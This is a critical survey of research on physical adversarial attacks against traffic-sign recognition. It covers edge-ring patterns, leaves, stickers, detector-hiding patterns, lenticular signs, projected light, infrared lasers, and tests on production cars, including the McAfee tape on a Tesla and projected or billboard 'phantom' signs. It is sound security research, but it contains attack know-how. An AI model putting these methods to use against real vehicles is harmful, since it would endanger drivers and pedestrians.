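Most sticker attacks cover part of the number or symbol, which is where drivers look. In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji and colleagues instead changed only a narrow ring along the sign's edge, which leaves the digits on a speed-limit sign untouched. They call the method TSEP-Attack.

The method uses an existing image-segmentation model to find the outline of the sign. A second network then fills the ring with a pattern. Training rewards this network for lowering the classifier's score for the correct sign and penalises it for colours and textures that stand out from their surroundings. As in earlier physical attacks, the method averages over random rotations, sizes and lighting. The attack is untargeted, so any wrong answer counts as a success.

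Ji and colleagues tested the attack on 265 TSRD images, five from each of 53 classes, using only images that all the classifiers had classified correctly. With white-box access, the best success rates during training were 84% on GTSRB-CNN and 80% on ResNet50. The best rates on ResNet18 and MobileNetV3 were 89% and 92%, but the paper's text and table differ on which rate belongs to which network.

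These results do not fully agree with the comparison of test networks. GTSRB-CNN was no easier to fool than the three generic designs, two of which were fooled more often. The studies used different pictures and gave the attacker different aims, and forcing any error is easier than forcing a chosen one. A network that resists one attack may therefore not resist another, and replacing LISA-CNN with a single generic network would not make a test reliable.

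To measure transfer, Ji and colleagues took altered pictures that had fooled one network and showed them to the other three. Up to 74% fooled a second network. This figure excludes pictures on which the original attack failed. If an attack fools the network it was made on in 84% of cases and 74% of those transfer, only about 62% of the original pictures fool both. Pictures made on the three generic networks transferred poorly to GTSRB-CNN, perhaps because its design differs more. All four networks learned from the same dataset, which helps transfer.

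The team printed some of the most transferable examples on A4 paper and photographed them with a phone from 0.5 to 1.5 metres. The attack succeeded 78% of the time on GTSRB-CNN, for which the team had made the patterns, and between 43% and 52% of the time on the other networks. The success rate fell as the phone moved away, even over this short range.

The study measured visibility by computer. One of its four scores, structural similarity, compares the altered picture with the original and equals 1 when they are identical. The edge ring averaged 0.93, an attack that imitates shadows 0.82, and a many-step gradient attack on the whole picture 0.78. An ordinary square patch, which is not designed to blend in, scored best at 0.96. This score covers the whole picture, so an attack that leaves most pixels alone does well even if the part it changes is garish. The ring covers less than a tenth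 of the picture on average. The study also allowed a colour difference slightly above the level its own scale describes as clearly noticeable. A test with people would be needed to find out whether drivers would notice the ring.

### Fallen leaves

In *Fall Leaf Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification*, Etim and Szefer (2024) pasted pictures of leaves onto pictures of signs, reasoning that a leaf on a real sign would look like an accident. They used one picture each of five American signs (stop, yield, merge, turn right and pedestrian crossing), none of which was a speed-limit sign. They tried a maple, an oak and a poplar leaf on each sign, using a program to search through positions, eight rotations and sizes of up to half the sign's area.

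For 10 of the 15 pairs of sign and leaf, the search found a placement that made the network misclassify the sign. All three leaves made the network classify the "merge" sign as "pedestrian crossing" with about 97% confidence. Only the maple leaf made it misclassify the stop sign, with 59% confidence, and no leaf made it misclassify the yield sign.

The two-in-three figure counts pairs for which at least one of many leaf placements caused an error. The paper does not estimate how often a leaf that lands at random would cause one. The search also needed the network's answer and confidence for each trial placement, which someone at the roadside would not have. The target was LISA-CNN trained on LISA, the combination that failed every time in the printed-sign test above, and the study did not try the successful placements on any other network.

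Etim and Szefer measured how the leaves changed the edges that a standard image-processing program finds in the picture, but not how visible or suspicious the leaves are. The brightness along these edges changed by 7.5% on average in successful attacks and by 3.7% in failed ones, which they suggest might help to detect attacks. But three of the five failures involved the same yield sign, so the difference may come from the signs rather than from whether the attack worked. A leaf that covers half a sign may also hide its meaning from drivers, in which case the network's mistake is not adversarial in the usual sense.

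### What a cropped picture leaves out

Stored images let researchers isolate the effect of one factor, such as the training data or a defence like adversarial training, far more cleanly than tests on a road. A researcher can show a network the same sign with and without a sticker, then replace the sticker's computed pattern with a plain one of the same size, keeping everything else the same. This can be repeated for thousands of images in an afternoon.

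The number of trials can still overstate the evidence, because trials on pictures of the same sign tend to succeed or fail together. GTSRB has 30 pictures of each physical sign, so its 12,630 test pictures show only about 421 signs, perhaps 140 of them speed-limit signs. In the competition described above, a single overexposed right-of-way sign caused more than 15% of the winning committee's errors.

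Cropping the images removes a large part of the task. Each GTSRB picture contains one sign and a narrow border, as Institut für Neuroinformatik's *GTSRB Dataset* specifies, so the network doesn't have to find the sign. It only has to choose one of 43 signs, and it cannot answer that there is no sign. Such an experiment can measure misclassification, but not whether a car would miss the sign altogether or how often it would mistake something else for a sign. Wilson and colleagues found that, in full road scenes, detectors tend to mistake billboards, shop signs, yard-sale notices and even licence plates for traffic signs without any attack. Some attack studies do include a detector, among them DARTS, the method for printed signs mentioned earlier.

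In a purely digital test, the pattern also reaches the network with its colours intact and at a larger size than a car's camera may capture. Ji and colleagues used pictures 128 pixels across, in which the ring is a few pixels wide. When a sign first becomes legible to a car, it may be 30 pixels across, with a ring about one pixel wide. Blur from the car's motion can then mix the ring with the background. Blur and distance mostly hinder the attacker, but they also make the digits harder to read, so the network is less certain even before the attack.

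Finally, these tests give a success rate per picture, which is a poor guide to the success rate over a car's whole approach to a sign. GTSRB's test pictures are shuffled so that nobody can use one picture of a sign to help classify the next. The training pictures are still in sequence, so researchers could set some sequences aside and report success per approach with almost no extra work.

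## Stickers, printed signs and light tested on research models

A pattern computed on a stored image may not work once it is printed and filmed from a changing viewpoint. To test this, researchers alter a real or printed sign, film it, and run the footage through a network they choose. These tests are closer to driving conditions than tests on stored images, but they still don't use a car's own network.

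Most of these tests used stop signs, but they are relevant to speed-limit recognition because in several of them the model misread the stop sign as a speed-limit sign. A car that made this error would miss the stop sign and register a false speed limit.

### Stickers that turn a stop sign into a 45

Eykholt and colleagues tested Robust Physical Perturbations, the sticker method described earlier, on LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN, with white-box access to both. They altered the stop sign with a full-size poster that made it look slightly faded, stickers that imitated graffiti with the words LOVE and HATE, or abstract black and white stickers. They aimed to make LISA-CNN read the sign as a 45 mph limit.

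In the stationary test, the team photographed each sign from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet (1.5 to 12 metres) away and up to 60 degrees to the side. A photograph counted as a success only if the network gave the chosen wrong answer and had read the clean sign correctly from the same position. LISA-CNN read the clean sign correctly every time. It read both the poster and the black and white patches as a speed limit of 45 in all 15 photographs, and read the graffiti that way in 10. With similar patches, GTSRB-CNN read the stop sign as an 80 km/h limit in 12 of 15 photographs.

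With 15 photographs, each one accounts for almost 7 percentage points of the success rate. Some of the successes were also narrow. From 5 feet away and 15 degrees to the side, LISA-CNN gave the patched sign a 39% chance of being a speed-limit-45 sign and a 30% chance of being a stop sign. GTSRB-CNN's classification changed with a small change of angle. At 15 feet, it was 98% confident of a speed-limit-80 sign from straight ahead and 90% confident of a stop sign from 15 degrees to the side.

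For the drive-by test, the researchers fixed a smartphone in a car, started filming about 250 feet (76 metres) from the sign, and drove towards it at up to 20 mph. They classified every tenth frame. LISA-CNN classified the sign as 45 in all of these frames with the poster and in 84.8% with the patches. In 87.5% of frames, GTSRB-CNN gave the wrong answer the researchers were aiming for.

In all these tests, a person cropped the sign out of each frame before the network classified it, more neatly than a car's software would. When the team cropped the patched signs partly at random, LISA-CNN read 70% as the chosen limit and GTSRB-CNN read 60%, down from 100% and 80% in the stationary test. In most of the cases that made up the difference, the network still misread the sign.

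The team compared its stickers with clean signs but not with plain stickers of the same size. However, just covering part of the sign would be unlikely to make a network repeatedly output "45" from different positions. The choice of network is a bigger concern, since LISA-CNN was the easiest to fool of the eight designs in the later comparison.

Eykholt and colleagues also altered the arrow on a right-turn warning sign to make LISA-CNN classify it as a stop sign, which it did in 11 of 15 photographs. In three of the other four, it classified the sign as a different warning sign, and the researchers suspect that small changes are enough to make the model confuse signs that look alike. Speed-limit signs differ from one another only in their digits, so making a model mistake one limit for another may be easier than making it mistake a stop sign for a speed limit.

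### The argument that movement defeats the attack

While this work was under way, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*. They argued that an altered sign fools a camera only from certain distances and angles. A car passes through many distances, so it would read the sign correctly in most frames, and a majority vote over frames would give the right answer.

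Researchers tested YOLO, a detector that finds and labels everyday objects in a single pass. They altered images of stop signs using three standard methods, printed them on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. At 0.5 metres, YOLO detected 65% of the unaltered printed signs but only 29% of those altered by the many-step gradient method. At 1.5 metres, the attack made almost no difference, with detection rates of 28% and 27%.

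The group also fixed printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO rarely made a mistake. It mistook one altered sign for a sports ball in two frames but recognised it in all the others.

These results were correct for the patterns tested, but those patterns were poor candidates for a successful attack. Lu and colleagues had computed each one for a single picture, without averaging over views. They also acknowledged that their method needlessly targeted parts of YOLO's output unrelated to stop signs. At 1.5 metres, YOLO missed most of the clean signs too, so the test at that distance could show little effect from the attack.

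In their own data, one set of altered signs worked better from further away. These signs were made to fool a classifier instead of the detector, and had coarser patterns. At 0.5 metres they were recognised 47% of the time, against 67% for clean signs. At 1.5 metres the rates were 7% and 30%. This suggests that coarse patterns work better at a distance than fine ones.

### Classifiers and detectors

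The stickers made by Eykholt and colleagues had still worked when filmed from a moving car, which seemed to refute the argument about distance. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) disagreed in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. They ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the original videos. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions of the image and then labels each one. Both systems detected the altered signs about as well as real ones. The group gave no counts because it considered the effect too obvious to need a statistical test.

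Lu and colleagues argued that Eykholt's team had attacked a classifier, and that using cropped pictures had removed most of the difficulty. Cropping a sign closely and resizing it to 32 by 32 pixels makes distant and near signs look much the same. A detector has to draw its own box around the sign, usually a little inaccurately, so the adversarial pattern lands in a different place each time. YOLO also bases each prediction on at least 64 by 64 pixels and on the scenery around the sign. An attacker would have to overcome all of this at once, and they saw no evidence that anyone had.

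The distinction between the two kinds of network is sound, and the drop under random cropping supports it. However, the experiment was a one-sided test of the sticker method. Eykholt's team had computed the stickers for LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN, so the reply tested whether they transferred to a very different kind of network. YOLO's training data contained stop signs but no speed limits, so YOLO could not have output "45" whatever the stickers looked like. The experiment did not test a pattern computed for a detector.

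Three members of the group soon tried this. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) filmed stop signs from an approaching camera and computed patterns that lowered Faster R-CNN's score for "stop sign" across many frames. When they digitally pasted one pattern into their video, the detector found the sign in 1 of 110 frames, compared with all 110 for the clean sign.

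The researchers then printed three patterns, stuck them to a real stop sign and drove past. The two milder patterns made little difference. The third, which was so strong that the sign looked badly defaced, roughly halved the detection rate. Faster R-CNN detected the altered sign in 78 of 209 frames (37%), compared with 151 of 205 (74%) for a clean sign nearby. The clean sign was smaller, so if anything the comparison understates the effect.

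The attack's effect depended heavily on the background. In front of trees, the detector found the defaced sign in 17% of frames and the clean one in 92%. Against the sky, the figures were 49% and 63%, and when the car was close, the detector found the defaced sign in 48 of 51 frames. The detector would therefore have worked by the time a driver approaching that sign under an open sky needed it. The group also tried confining the pattern to a small region, as a sticker would, but mostly failed.

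### Hiding a stop sign from a detector

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, adapted their method to YOLO v2, a newer version of the detector. YOLO v2 divides the image into 19 by 19 cells and makes five predictions in each, or 1,805 in total. The attack has to push the stop-sign probability of every prediction below the detection threshold. At each step, the method therefore finds the prediction with the highest stop-sign probability and lowers that probability.

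The team's early patterns failed when the sign moved to another part of the image, much as Lu and colleagues had predicted. To fix this, they placed and rotated the sign at random while computing the patterns. They also penalised abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, which produced smoother patterns that worked from further away.

The researchers filmed the altered signs, starting 30 feet (9 metres) away and stopping when the sign left the picture, and counted the frames in which the detector missed it. They had computed the patterns for YOLO v2, so the Faster R-CNN results measure how well the patterns work on a detector they weren't designed for.

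| Detector and place | Poster over the whole sign | Two stickers |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2, indoors | 202 of 236 frames (85.6%) | 210 of 247 (85.0%) |
| YOLO v2, outdoors | 156 of 215 (72.5%) | 146 of 230 (63.5%) |
| Faster R-CNN, indoors | 189 of 220 (85.9%) | 146 of 248 (58.9%) |
| Faster R-CNN, outdoors | 84 of 209 (40.2%) | 47 of 249 (18.9%) |

The paper reports no matching counts for a clean sign, so the pattern may not have caused all of these misses. A later study with such a control, *NaturalAE* (2020), reports that printed stop signs fooled both YOLO v2 and a version of Faster R-CNN from various distances and angles, while the detectors recognised the clean sign in all 45 indoor and all 45 outdoor photographs.

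These tests settled part of the dispute by showing that a printed pattern can hide a sign from a detector over a range of distances and angles, if the attacker designs it for a detector and makes it bold. Lu and colleagues were right that a pattern made for a classifier does not automatically fool a detector, and that moving outdoors weakens the attack. Stickers tested outdoors, on a detector that the attacker had not used to design them, succeeded in fewer than one frame in five.

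The tests did not show whether a car would miss the sign. Both groups assumed that a car would rely on what it detected in the majority of frames. By that standard, the stickers worked outdoors against YOLO v2, which missed the sign in 63.5% of frames. But it found the sign in the other 84 frames, and a car that stores a sign after one correct reading would need only one of them. The timing of these detections was also bad for the attacker, because they became very frequent as the stickered sign began to leave the picture.

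The test range was also short. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 9 metres in about two thirds of a second, and it may have recognised the sign well before that. Testing at greater distances would not necessarily help the attacker. Eykholt and colleagues noticed that in poor light, from far away or at sharp angles, the camera recorded only the sign's shape, main colours and lettering, so the fine detail of the pattern was lost and the attack failed.

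The same paper describes an early example of an appearing attack, which makes a detector report a sign that isn't there. The team stuck printed patches on a cupboard and an office wall, and YOLO v2 reported stop signs there in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video. The researchers called these results preliminary, and the camera was never more than 10 feet (3 metres) away. However, this kind of attack could succeed even if the detector reports the false sign in only 25% of frames.

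*Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes a dotted sticker that goes on the camera instead of the sign. The sticker stays in the same place in every frame, which avoids the problem of changing distance. However, the attacker needs access to the victim's car, whereas anyone can reach a road sign.

### Altered speed limits, logos and blank discs

In *DARTS*, Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018) came closer to the conditions of a speed-limit sign on a road. They used a conventional program to find circles in the image, so no person had to crop it, and a neural network trained on GTSRB to classify whatever the program found.

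The team altered ordinary traffic signs, company logos and plain coloured discs. The classifier cannot report that an image contains no sign, so it labels even a logo or a disc as one. This normally does little harm, because the label for a logo changes from view to view and has low confidence, so the system can discard it. After a logo was altered, however, the network identified it as the same sign with high confidence in most of 100 simulated views.

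For the road test, the researchers printed six posters and put them on a pole beside the road. Two showed speed-limit signs altered to be read as a different limit, two showed discs and two showed logos. The researchers drove towards the pole from about 25 metres away at about 16 km/h and classified every fifth frame. Of the frames in which the system found a sign, the altered speed-limit signs produced the intended wrong limit in 92.8%. The success rate was 96.5% for the discs and 52.5% for the logos.

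This is the most direct evidence among the printed-sign studies that a computed pattern can make a system read one speed limit as another from a moving car. The researchers thought that choosing two speed limits might have helped the attack. The test also favoured the attack because the car was slow, the round poster could easily pass the circle-finding stage, and the formula left out frames in which the system found no sign.

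Selection had a larger influence than any of these. The team printed only patterns that had already performed well in simulation. To test transfer, the researchers tried patterns made for one network on a second network trained on the same pictures. In the digital test, the success rates were 7% for traffic signs, 14% for logos and 3% for discs. The rates they reported for the road videos on the second network were higher, at 97%, 33% and 98%, because they gave the result for the best poster of each kind. An attacker could also choose the best poster, but against a car he would first have to find out which one it is.

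### Signs that change with the viewing angle

The same team proposed a sign that shows one image to the driver and another to the camera. It uses lenticular printing, the technique behind postcards whose picture changes when tilted. The maker cuts two images into thin strips, interleaves them, and covers them with a sheet of narrow lenses. Each lens magnifies a strip of one image or the other, depending on the viewing angle.

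Sitawarin and colleagues made three signs whose image changes with the viewing height, including one that switched between a speed limit of 60 and "no passing". They fixed the signs to an indoor surface and photographed them with a phone from 1.9 metres away at three heights. The network correctly classified the image visible from each height with 100% confidence. A person looking from the camera's position would have read the same sign. Adversarial training would be useless against this attack because the network made no error.

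The geometry makes this attack implausible for an ordinary car. With the lenses used, the driver's and the camera's lines of sight had to differ by at least 12.5 degrees for different images to be visible. If the driver's eyes and the camera are half a metre apart, that happens only within about 2.3 metres of the sign, when the car has practically passed it. At 25 metres the difference is little more than one degree, so the same image is visible from both positions. The image may change as the car approaches, but it will change for the driver at almost the same moment as for the camera.

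### An attempt to reproduce GRAPHITE

Most of the studies above report successes by the people who designed the attack. In one case, outsiders tried to repeat such a result with GRAPHITE, a method that automatically chooses where to put the stickers on the sign.

*GRAPHITE* (Feng, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2020) starts with a pattern that covers the whole sign and removes parts of it step by step, as long as the pattern still works in enough simulated views. One version of the attack has white-box access, while the other uses only the network's final answer. For each attempted change, the second version counts the simulated views in which the pattern fools the network, which gives it a graded score even though each answer is either right or wrong.

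The team used this black-box version to attack a GTSRB network, testing all 1,806 combinations of a real sign and a wrong answer. On average, the patterns covered 17% of the picture and worked in 78% of simulated views. In a field test, the network classified a stop sign altered with stickers as a 30 km/h limit in 201 of 210 photographs (95.7%).

Each pattern took an average of 126,000 queries, which is feasible for someone who has the recognition software on a computer. Someone who had to show signs to a car and read the dashboard would need almost three months without a break, at one query a minute. Patterns that didn't have to work from different viewpoints took only 566 queries on average, but they are of little use on a road.

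Three years later, Hamon and Junklewitz of the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tried to reproduce the white-box version in *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2023). They wanted to know how seriously a security analyst should take such an attack. They had to correct technical problems in the published code and work out settings that the original paper did not state.

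They largely succeeded in simulation. Their own program produced patterns that worked in 75% of simulated views, compared with 78% in the original paper. But this held only for the kinds of view used to compute the patterns. With a different set of simulated views, the average success rate fell to 55%, apparently because the patterns had been fitted too closely to the original kinds of view. The rate also varied greatly from one pair of signs to another.

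Harsher conditions reduced the success rate further. In another series of simulations, it was 70% without added disturbances, 35% when the picture was much brighter, and 23% when the perspective changed. It fell to between 7% and 18% when the researchers combined changes in perspective, brightness and colour with small errors in placing and printing the sticker. Some of these disturbances may be stronger than a car would normally meet, so the figures don't predict how often the attack would succeed on the road. They do show how much a reported success rate depends on the conditions researchers choose to simulate.

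Hamon and Junklewitz then printed patterns and stuck them to a real European stop sign in a laboratory. Changes in lighting did little to weaken the attack, but moving or adjusting the camera slightly could make it succeed or fail. They tested this informally and gave no success rate. Despite their expertise, they could not find a reliable way to make working stickers in the time they had, and they concluded that an attack on a real road would require considerable knowledge and resources.

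This failure does not refute the original field test, which used the black-box version and its own stickers. It is also weaker evidence than a careful failure would be, because the testers were under time pressure. Still, two specialists with the published code could not make one of the better documented attacks work dependably in a laboratory. A vandal is unlikely to do better, though a determined group with months to spare might.

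### How the printed-sign tests compare

| Test | Sign and intended error | Distance | Movement | Attacker's access | What counts as a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues, stationary | Stop sign read as 45 mph or 80 km/h | 1.5 to 12 m | None | White-box | A photograph read as the chosen limit |
| Eykholt and colleagues, drive-by | The same | From about 76 m | Up to 32 km/h | White-box | A sampled frame, cropped by hand |
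| Lu and colleagues, A4 prints | Stop sign missed | 0.5 and 1.5 m | None | White-box | A photograph in which the detector misses the sign |
| Lu and colleagues, defaced signs | Stop sign missed | Far, medium and near | Driving past | White-box | A frame in which the detector misses the sign |
| Eykholt and colleagues, detectors | Stop sign missed | From 9 m | Approaching camera | White-box, and transfer | A frame in which the detector misses the sign |
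| Sitawarin and colleagues, drive-by | One speed limit read as another; logo or disc read as a sign | From about 25 m | About 16 km/h | White-box, and transfer | A sampled frame read as the chosen sign, if the system found a sign |
| Sitawarin and colleagues, lenticular | One sign shown to the driver, another to the camera | 1.9 m | None | None needed | A photograph read as the image visible from there |
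| Hamon and Junklewitz, laboratory | Stop sign misread | Varied, indoors | None | White-box | No rate reported |

None of these tests counts a car's whole approach to a sign as one trial, so none gives the probability that a car driving past once would end up with the wrong limit. The road tests contain many frames but very few signs and drives. At 16 km/h, a car covers 25 metres in less than six seconds, which yields about 34 sampled frames. Three runs past the same poster on the same pole therefore yield about 100 frames.

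### Light instead of stickers

Stickers stay on the sign, where a road worker or the police can find them. Shining light on the sign leaves no trace, and the attacker can switch the light on for a single car, but it must be bright enough to show up against any other light falling on the sign.

In *SLAP* (2021), the attacker projects a computed pattern onto the sign. Unlike a sticker, a projector can only add light to a surface.

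Daylight is the main limit on this attack, because direct sunlight can reach about 100,000 lux, some 200 times the light in a well-lit office, and makes a projected pattern look faint. Moving the projector further away also dims the pattern, since the same beam spreads over four times the area at twice the distance. The attack is therefore mainly a threat at dusk, at night or in deep shade, and it needs a clear line from the projector to the sign. Researchers have tried a different attack on production cars, projecting an entire fake sign onto a road or wall.

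A shadow works the other way round, by taking light away. Zhong and colleagues (2022) used shadows to make a network misread a sign.

People are unlikely to report a shadow on a sign. But the attack needs strong light from one direction, so it fails under cloud, and the sun's direction changes by up to 15 degrees an hour. If the attacker holds an object one metre in front of the sign, the edge of its shadow can drift by about 4 centimetres in ten minutes, enough to spoil a chosen position. Trees and lamp posts cast shadows on signs every day, so a network with this weakness should sometimes misread signs without any attacker. The attack's success rate doesn't show how often this happens, because an attacker looks for the most harmful shadow.

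Drivers cannot see infrared light, but a camera without an infrared filter can record it. Sato and colleagues (2024) shone an infrared laser on the sign so that its reflection appeared in the camera's picture.

The attacker aims the laser at the stationary sign, which is easier than aiming at the lens of an approaching car. The attacker still needs a clear view of the sign, and the reflection has to stand out against the infrared in sunlight. A camera with an effective infrared filter records little or none of the laser light, so a success rate measured without such a filter cannot be applied to a car whose camera has one.

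An attacker could also mark the sign with a fluorescent ink that is hard to see until an ultraviolet lamp makes it glow. The ink could go unnoticed for some time, but someone would have to point a lamp at it when the target vehicle arrives, and daylight would hide a weak glow.

Retroreflective patches send light back towards its source, so a patch that looks dull by day shines when a car's headlights strike it. In an attack at night, the target car would supply the light, so the attacker would not need to time or aim a lamp. The driver sits close enough to the headlights to see the patch shine too, but at speed he may have little time to wonder about it.

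## Demonstrations on single production cars

On a production car, researchers can change the sign and observe what the car reports, but they can't see confidence scores or the camera's images. When an attack fails, they can only guess why. However, the test covers the whole process from the sign to the dashboard, including any combining of camera frames. Between 2019 and 2022, several teams published tests of this kind, each on one or two cars or on an add-on device.

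### Altered speed signs on a test track

Morgulis and colleagues at the car-electronics supplier Harman International tested whether computed patterns could fool a car whose software they had never seen. They based their method on DARTS and used the Carlini-Wagner objective, averaged over simulated views. DARTS fixes its set of views before the search begins, but they drew new ones at every step, so each pattern had to work under many more conditions. Their two surrogate networks, trained on the eight speed limits in GTSRB, classified 98% and 98.5% of clean signs correctly.

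The team expected few patterns to transfer, and printing hundreds of full-size signs would have been expensive, so they first screened the candidates on a television. They displayed about 1,500 altered signs and photographed them from 7 to 15 metres away and up to 45 degrees to the side. They then classified the photographs with a network that had not been used to make the patterns. The team would have preferred to show the screen to the car itself, but the car's sign recognition only works when it is moving.

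The researchers scored each altered sign by the share of viewing positions from which the network misread it, excluding positions from which the network also misread the clean version. About 100 of the 1,500 signs scored above 0.9. The researchers then chose a smaller set by hand, looking for high scores and a range of alterations from faint to obvious, and printed these signs at full size. The paper's text does not give the number printed.

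The researchers placed the printed signs, along with some clean ones, around a test track in the Negev desert in Israel. They drove a car past the signs for several laps at 30 to 70 km/h, varying its position in the lane, over several hours as the light changed. They recorded the speed limit that the recognition system reported on the car's internal data network. The paper does not name the car.

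About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those signs worked on almost every lap. The consistency matters because one misreading in ten laps might have been an ordinary mistake.

### What the 40% means

Altered signs produced four outcomes. The car read the original limit, it read the limit that Morgulis and colleagues had chosen, it did not react, or its sign recognition froze for about a minute. The team counted the chosen limit and the freeze as successes.

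The researchers had not expected the freezes and could not explain them, but counted them as successes because a freeze badly disrupts the system. At 50 km/h, a car covers more than 800 metres in a minute and might miss several signs. If any of the successful signs caused only freezes, the share that made the car report a wrong speed limit was lower than 40%.

By contrast, counting "no reaction" as a failure lowers the attack's success rate. The team reasoned that a car responds sensibly when it ignores a suspicious sign. A study of hiding attacks would have counted the same laps as successes.

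Across the four reactions, the only false limit the car reported was the one the team had designed the pattern to produce. The study is therefore good evidence that computed patterns can transfer to a production car.

The 40% rate covers only signs that the team had selected from 1,500 candidates. Nobody tested the rejected signs on the car, so the rate for all candidates is unknown. If all 100 signs that passed the television test would have fooled the car at the same rate, and none of the others would have, then about 40 of the 1,500, or 2.7%, would have worked. The true share could be higher, since some rejected signs might have fooled the car even though they did not reliably fool the screening network. It could also be lower, since the researchers picked the best of the 100 to test on the car.

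But an attacker can do the same screening. If they have the skill and patience to repeat the whole procedure against the same car, a reasonable estimate is that 40% of their printed signs would work. If each sign succeeded or failed independently, printing five would give a 92% chance that at least one worked. The attacker could identify the working signs by driving past them in a car of the same model.

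### A strip of tape on a 35 mph sign

The tape case mentioned earlier comes from the computer-security company McAfee. Its *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes 18 months of work that began with a webcam and the team's own image classifier. In the laboratory, stickers computed to mislead the classifier made it read a stop sign as "added lane" and a 35 mph sign as 45 mph. It still read the speed-limit sign correctly when the team placed stickers at random or partly covered the sign, so covering alone did not explain the errors.

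The team then tested two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X. Both had a camera with an EyeQ3 chip from Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance cameras to many carmakers. When the researchers put four stickers on a 35 sign, the car displayed 85. They removed stickers to find out when the error would stop, but it still occurred with only one piece of black electrical tape, about 2 inches (5 cm) long, that lengthened the middle bar of the 3.

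The car's error probably had more to do with the shape of the digit than with a pattern carried over from the laboratory classifier, although the test is often described as a success for computed attacks. The result with a single piece of tape suggests this simpler explanation. The errors also differed, as the altered 35 was classified as 45 in the laboratory examples that McAfee published, whereas the car read 85.

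McAfee describes the misreading as highly reproducible and lists the individual trials in a separate test matrix, but its main account gives no success rate to compare with Harman's 40%. A comparison would mean little anyway, because the Harman figure is a share of many different signs, while McAfee's team refined one alteration until it worked.

### How the Tesla came to accelerate

The misread sign alone did not change the car's speed. The team learned from owners' forums and Tesla's release notes that the cruise control could take its set speed from Speed Assist, the function that displays the limit. One of the company's researchers owned a Tesla with both functions, and the team used it for the driving test.

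*Here's What's Really Going on in That Video of a Tesla* (Stumpf, 2020) describes a video of the test in which the car rolls slowly and displays a speed limit of 85 mph. When the driver switches on the cruise control, the car accelerates hard, and the clip ends with it at 50 mph. McAfee states that the driver braked well before the car reached 85 mph.

Press reports claimed more than the test supports. According to MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour*, both cars sped up by 50 mph. According to The Register's *Researchers trick Tesla into massively breaking the speed limit* (2020), the tape was enough to make Teslas speed up to 85 mph. The headline figure of 50 matches the difference between the two limits, and also happens to be the car's speed when the clip ends. Since the car started from a slow roll, much of the acceleration in the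 video would have been lawful on a 35 mph road. The test did establish that the car adopted a false set speed and exceeded the real limit while accelerating toward it.

The effect apparently occurred only when the driver first engaged the cruise control by tapping its lever twice. If the camera had misread the sign by then, the cruise control engaged every time. According to FenderBender's *Researchers Trick Tesla into Speeding* (2020), Steve Povolny, who led the McAfee group, said the team could not explain why the order of these steps was essential because the system was proprietary. This evidence suggests that a driver who already had the cruise control set to 35 would not have felt the car surge forward at the sign. Stumpf points out that the cruise control would still have kept its distance from a car in front.

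McAfee's researchers also tried the altered sign on a 2020 car with the latest Mobileye camera, in what they called very limited testing, and it did not fool the car. They did not name the car, but it cannot have been a new Tesla, because Tesla had stopped using Mobileye cameras by then. The result shows that this particular weakness was gone from that camera, or at least harder to trigger, but a slightly different strip of tape might still have worked.

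Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at Duke University, told Fortune (2020) that the issue was a broader weakness in the systems that power self-driving cars, not specific to Tesla or Mobileye. Research on other networks supports her claim for adversarial examples in general. The tape test adds little further evidence, since it involved one generation of one camera, and the same alteration did not fool the next camera tested.

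### Mobileye's objection

A Mobileye spokesperson told Gizmodo that the company did not consider the taped sign an adversarial attack because such stickers "can confuse a human eye". The company suggested to MIT Technology Review that even a person would read the modified sign as 85. It added that it had designed the system to support human drivers, and that autonomous cars would also use other sources, such as crowdsourced maps.

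If the test is what a person would read, Mobileye is right only if drivers also see 85. McAfee had already noted that many people who saw the taped sign did not realise anyone had altered it. Gizmodo cites this against Mobileye, but it does not answer the objection, because somebody who mistakes the sign for a genuine 85 will not notice an alteration either. The researchers' account mentions no test in which they asked people what number they saw.

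The left side of an 8 is closed above and below the middle, while a 3 is open in both places. The tape extends the bar between the two openings but does not close them. At close range, most people would probably still see a 3 with a long middle bar. From far enough away, the openings blur and the two digits become hard to tell apart. A camera also captures few pixels of the sign at that distance. So Mobileye may be right about what a driver sees when the sign first becomes readable, but wrong about what the driver sees just before passing it.

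Drivers also have more to go on than the digits. The Register noted that 85 mph limits are uncommon, and Jalopnik's *Test Confirms A Tesla Can Be Fooled Into Speeding* argued that nearly all drivers would at least suspect a mistake if they misread a 35 mph sign that way. The Tesla accepted 85 as its set speed. This is the weakest point in Mobileye's position. Even if the taped 3 looks exactly like an 8, a car that acts on the number without checking whether it is plausible has a problem that affects people on the road, whether or not the tape counts as an adversarial attack.

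### Projected and split-second signs

A camera can also correctly read an image of a sign where there is no physical sign. *MobilBye* (2019) notes that attacks with computed patterns are complicated and require a deep understanding of the target system. The study instead used a projector to make an off-the-shelf Mobileye unit report projected images as traffic signs. It described this as effectively controlling the car remotely, which is an overstatement because a unit of this kind warns the driver and does not operate the brakes or accelerator.

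*Phantom of the ADAS*, a larger study by Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel, covers some of the same material. In it, a phantom is a flat image that a driver-assistance system treats as a real object. The team tested a Tesla Model X, with two generations of Tesla's own hardware (2.5 and 3), and the Mobileye 630, an add-on unit. The first version of the paper, published in January 2020, reports that phantoms made a car brake, steer towards the lane of oncoming traffic and notify the driver of false road signs.

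In the later version, the team also did this without a roadside projector, by briefly inserting a road sign into an advertisement on a digital billboard. Nassi and colleagues report on their project page that a stop sign shown for 125 milliseconds made the Tesla, driving on Autopilot, stop in the middle of the road.

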